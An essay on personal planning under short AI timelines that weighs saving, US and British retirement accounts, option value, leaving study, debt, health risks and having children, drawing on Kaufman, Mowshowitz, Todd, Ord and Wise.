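The possibility that AI will take over most jobs is a reason to save more. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modelled households whose wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much of the AI workforce they control. A household that is 10% richer gets 10% more of it, along with the pay that human workers used to earn. These households initially save about 80% of their income. If wealth doesn't affect control of the AI workforce, they save less than usual and draw down their savings for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect growth of 30% a year to make them rich anyway.

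Maresca calls the 80% figure extreme. All the households in the model are identical, so they all save heavily and none gains an advantage over the others. In reality, an ordinary saver would be competing with billionaires. The model also leaves out extinction. It is useful for showing that two people who agree about when AI will arrive can have opposite incentives to save, if one expects everyone to share the proceeds and the other expects the owners to keep them.

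Wages might also rise before they fall. In a 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, the career-advice charity he co-founded, Benjamin Todd described an economic model by Epoch AI. In the model, AI goes from doing 10% of tasks in 2026 to all of them by the early 2030s. Human wages rise tenfold, and crash only several years after full automation. If people keep just 1% of tasks, wages never crash. A worker who relied on this model to put off saving until the boom would be taking a risk, because the model describes average wages, and a particular worker may lose their job long before the average falls.

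Some people plan to buy shares in AI companies. This is a sensible hedge in principle, because the shares might do best in the same future where the buyers' own pay disappears. In *Personal AI Planning* (2024), Kaufman thought that markets were underestimating AI but had not acted on this, because it is hard to pick winners that others have missed. Mowshowitz objects that buying shares in a company short of funds helps it build dangerous AI sooner.

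Allison Schrager makes the simplest argument for saving in her Bloomberg column (2026) replying to Elon Musk, which is that people save because they don't know what will happen, and Musk doesn't know either. This is a good reason to keep saving, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to save 8% or 12%.

### Savings that stay within reach

In the United States, at least, retirement savings are easier to withdraw early than many people with short timelines think. They avoid pensions because they don't want to lock money away until 2060. Kaufman's *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* considers the Roth 401(k), a workplace account that people fund with after-tax income. A saver can move the money into a Roth IRA, a similar personal account, and then withdraw their contributions without tax or penalty. After five years, there are ways to withdraw the investment gains too, such as a series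 of regular payments or a claim of hardship.

A Roth account, like an ordinary investment account, takes money that has already been taxed. A saver who expects the world to end by 2035 therefore gives up little by choosing the Roth, and pays no tax on the growth if the world carries on. Kaufman cautions that a worker may need the employer's permission or may have to leave the job first, and that money for a house deposit doesn't belong in the account.

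These accounts also suit people who fear losing their jobs. American bankruptcy law protects roughly the first $1.5 million in them, and most means tests for public benefits count ordinary savings but not retirement savings. Someone laid off in 2032 could keep their retirement savings and still qualify for benefits.

An employer match makes the case stronger. Suppose a worker puts $1,000 into a traditional 401(k), which takes money before tax, and the employer adds another $1,000. If the worker withdraws it all early and pays the 10% penalty, $1,800 is left before income tax, compared with $1,000 if the worker had taken the original contribution as pay. The worker only has to stay in the job long enough to keep the employer's share.

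Other countries are stricter. In Britain, most people can't withdraw money from a private pension before age 55, or 57 from April 2028. A British saver with a short timeline therefore has more reason to keep some savings outside a pension.

### When waiting pays

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until you know more. Suppose a couple in Ohio are thinking of selling their house and moving to San Francisco to work on AI. They see a 60% chance that AI is moving fast, in which case the move would be worth $100,000 to them, counting everything they care about. If AI is moving slowly, it would leave them $100,000 worse off. Moving now is worth, on average,

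0.6 × $100,000 − 0.4 × $100,000 = $20,000

Suppose that waiting a year would cut the gain from $100,000 to $80,000. If they knew by then whether AI was fast, they would move only if it was, and waiting would be worth 0.6 × $80,000, or $48,000. If they learned nothing and moved anyway, waiting would be worth only $8,000. Waiting beats moving now only if the year's news is right more than about 68% of the time.

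Waiting makes sense when you lose little by it and useful information is coming. People often forget the second condition. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that the uncertainty about AI probably won't clear up until events are already happening, when it will be too late for most good responses. He compares politicians who wait for certainty to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

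The couple's third choice is to rent out the house and live in a rented flat in San Francisco for a year to see how they like it. They would get much of the gain if AI advances quickly, and they could go home if it doesn't. Kaufman reasoned similarly about a smaller purchase. He wondered whether buying solar panels had been a mistake, because the money might have been more useful in a form that was easier to move.

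### Leave of absence or dropping out

A student who wants to work on AI safety can usually do the same job on a year's leave as after withdrawing. If AI progress turns out to be slow, the student on leave can return. Leave may end a scholarship or a student visa, and some employers want a longer commitment. But where a university allows leave, withdrawing first seems hard to justify.

Deciding whether to leave at all is harder. Todd told 80,000 Hours that someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to do 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. Suppose, using the lower figure, that a student who leaves now does one unit of good whatever happens, while one who stays and builds a career does ten if there is time and none if there isn't. Leaving is then better only if the chance of running out of time is above 90%.

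People who favour leaving reasonably answer that work done early may count for more if time is short, because few others are doing it. If it counts five times as much, the threshold drops from 90% to 64%. Nobody has measured either multiplier. Todd advises most young people to plan for a timeline somewhat longer than the shortest plausible one. He says established people can concentrate on the short one because they have less to gain from more experience.

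Todd also suggests testing a career change before making it by taking an introductory course, talking to people in the field, doing a small project, and applying for jobs or for fellowships of three months to two years. The jobs are competitive, and someone who gets no offers can spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere before trying again. The only benefit of resigning before applying is more time to fill in applications.

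### Debt

Borrowing looks attractive to anyone who doubts they will have to repay, but if they survive, they will owe the full debt and also need a pension. A $10,000 loan at 8% interest grows to about $21,600 in ten years. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction by then might expect to repay $10,800 on average, barely more than they borrowed, but they will actually owe either nothing or $21,600.

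Mowshowitz advises against large debts even for someone as pessimistic as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2023 thought that AGI could come very soon and seemed inevitable by 2050. Even on that view, a loan could fall due many years before AGI arrived. Mowshowitz makes an exception for mortgages, which offer cheap long-term credit and a place to live. But owning a house makes it harder to move, so someone who may want to relocate for work might prefer to rent.

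### Health risks taken in the hope of cures

Some people justify smoking by saying AI will soon cure cancer, but this is a weak reason to smoke. It depends on AI arriving soon, going well, and curing this particular disease before the smoker gets it. If any of these fails, the smoker is worse off. Even if they all come true, the smoker will have decades of extra life in which to benefit from good health. Only someone nearly certain of extinction would lose out by giving up smoking or motorcycles.

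Putting off treatment is different because it can sometimes preserve the option of getting a better treatment later. Kaufman expects medicine to improve faster than it has recently, so he is a little more willing to live with painful wrists and other joint problems. Someone whose doctor proposes risky surgery for a stable condition might reason the same way. But many conditions get worse without treatment, and waiting can then rule out treatments that would have worked earlier. A patient can ask the doctor whether their condition is likely to get worse, and the answer doesn't depend on AI.

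### Having children

Each year that a couple put off having a child lowers their chance of having one. Habbema and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a couple who want a 90% chance of having one child without IVF should start trying by the time the woman is 32, or by 27 if they want two. If they start when she is 41, their chance of having one child is about 50%. Waiting a year to see how AI develops therefore reduces a couple's chances much less when the woman is 27 than when she is 39.

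Some people with short timelines reply that fertility medicine will be so good in the 2030s that women need not hurry. They may be right, but a hedge should protect a woman if AI progress is slow, and this plan also depends on fast progress. If progress is slow, she will have delayed having children for a transformation that didn't come, and the treatment she was counting on won't exist either.

Other disagreements about children are partly factual, so two people who want children equally could still choose differently. In the discussion of *Mourning a life without AI*, one person put the chance of doom at about two in three and pointed out that doom within 19 years would stop them raising a child to 18. The other thought the chance of a family dying within 20 years was far below 1%.

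Mowshowitz thinks most people who want children should have them, even if the world then ends, and would "much rather exist for a bit than never exist at all." A commenter on the same post had decided against having children, not wanting them to die early. Kaufman suggests asking how much of the wish for a child depends on the distant future. Someone who mainly hopes for grandchildren has more to lose from a short timeline than someone who would love having a toddler.

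Work on AI safety is another reason people give for not having children. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise accepts that some people may care more about that work than about having a family, and that others may choose a family even though it will distract them from the work. Wise objects to treating childlessness as a sign of dedication, which would be "corrosive" for the field. It would also push people towards an irreversible choice because of what their colleagues think.

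### The case for bold action

Spending the next ten years protecting a pension could be the worst mistake of all if AI may kill everyone in that time, even though caution has so far seemed to require little sacrifice. Work aimed at the next few years is more concrete than work aimed at 2045, and fewer people are doing it. It would matter most if AI arrived before governments had prepared. According to Todd, METR recently had about 30 projects it wanted to do and enough staff for one or two in the next quarter. A $5,000 pension contribution leaves a person with $5,000 less to give to work like this.

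In 2016, just after an AI program beat one of the world's best Go players, Todd's organisation told people it was a good time to start working on AI. Many of those who listened are now senior figures in safety research, charities and government, and Todd told 80,000 Hours that he almost wishes he had followed the advice more himself. Survivorship bias makes the advice look better than it was, because he is less likely to come across the people who tried and got nowhere. Still, someone who decided in 2016 to wait for proof would have waited about ten years.

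However, acting boldly can also mean taking on a long project. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to human survival, because he feared AGI was too close. He had time to finish it, and he counts it among the best things he has done. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview, he argues that the risk of AI doing the work first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth, or even by half. The project would still be the better choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one. People avoid such projects partly because they dread feeling like a "chump" if AI makes the work obsolete, but the bet may still have been reasonable.

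Acting boldly can also do harm. Mowshowitz warns that people who go into AI to make it safer mostly end up making it more powerful. If he is right, someone who gives up a secure career to work at an AI company could make the danger worse.

Ord adds that nobody has to prepare for every possible date. One researcher can work on what matters if AI arrives in 2028 and another on what matters if it arrives in 2045, so long as the field as a whole covers both. This argument is convincing for work but not for savings, because a researcher who planned for 2028 will still have to retire on their own money if AI comes later. Organisations that urge people to act as if time is short could take on some of that risk by paying into their staff's pensions and offering decent severance.

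### Sacrifices for a cause and sacrifices by a family

A person can take a big risk for a cause without giving up their own future. Someone who accepts a lower salary to work on AI safety may help prevent a disaster, and gains skills and colleagues even if none comes. Cashing in a pension to travel does nothing to prevent the disaster and leaves the person poorer if it doesn't happen. Both people may say they are acting on a short timeline, and sometimes one person does both kinds of thing, such as quitting a job and also dropping their health insurance. Dropping the insurance adds nothing except proof of sincerity. Mowshowitz thinks nobody should give up a fallback just because critics demand that kind of proof.

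Spending a little more now is harmless, and may be wise. Mowshowitz suggests doing the most important things on a bucket list early, but thinks that living only for the present stops being fun within a year or so. Spending becomes harmful when it uses up what a household would need to start again if the forecast is wrong, and the Xhosa families who killed all their cattle had nothing left for that.

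The standard should be higher when other people will bear the consequences. A single person who sells a flat to fund a safety project risks their own comfort, but a parent who sells the family home also risks the comfort of a partner, who may see a 2% chance of extinction where the parent sees 60%, and of children, who can't weigh the evidence. At a minimum, it seems the parent should get the partner's agreement before spending the money. The fair course for children is to plan for an ordinary adulthood as well, because they have the most years to live in it. Kaufman takes AI seriously at work but says he is raising his children for something like "the world of the recent past", and Wise's children go to school.

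### Four choices under three outcomes

Kaufman defends this apparent inconsistency by arguing that how well he saved will hardly matter if everyone ends up rich or dead. His private decisions matter most if AI is no bigger than the internet. They would also matter if AI took people's jobs without making them rich, so the third outcome in the table covers both. Each choice dates from 2026, and the pension figures are based on growth of 5% a year above inflation, as before.

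| Choice in 2026 | AI kills everyone in 2036 | AI brings abundance in 2036 | People still need money in 2060 | Possible hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip pension contributions of $5,000 a year until 2036 | $50,000 more to spend first | $50,000 more to spend, before things got cheap | About $213,000 less in 2060 | Pay in half, and at least enough to get any employer match |
| Drop out two years before graduating, for an AI safety job | Two more years of work on the danger | Little lost if few people need a degree | Experience but no degree, and a harder return to study each year | Take a leave of absence and set a date to decide |
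| Put off a first child from age 32 to 40 | At most two years with a child instead of ten | A later child, perhaps with better fertility treatment | Not much better than an even chance of a child without IVF | Decide sooner, or freeze eggs while young |
| Take an AI safety job for $20,000 a year less, and keep saving | $200,000 less to spend, and ten years of trying to prevent it | $200,000 less, which soon stops mattering | $200,000 less, but a full pension and ten years' experience | Try a short fellowship first |
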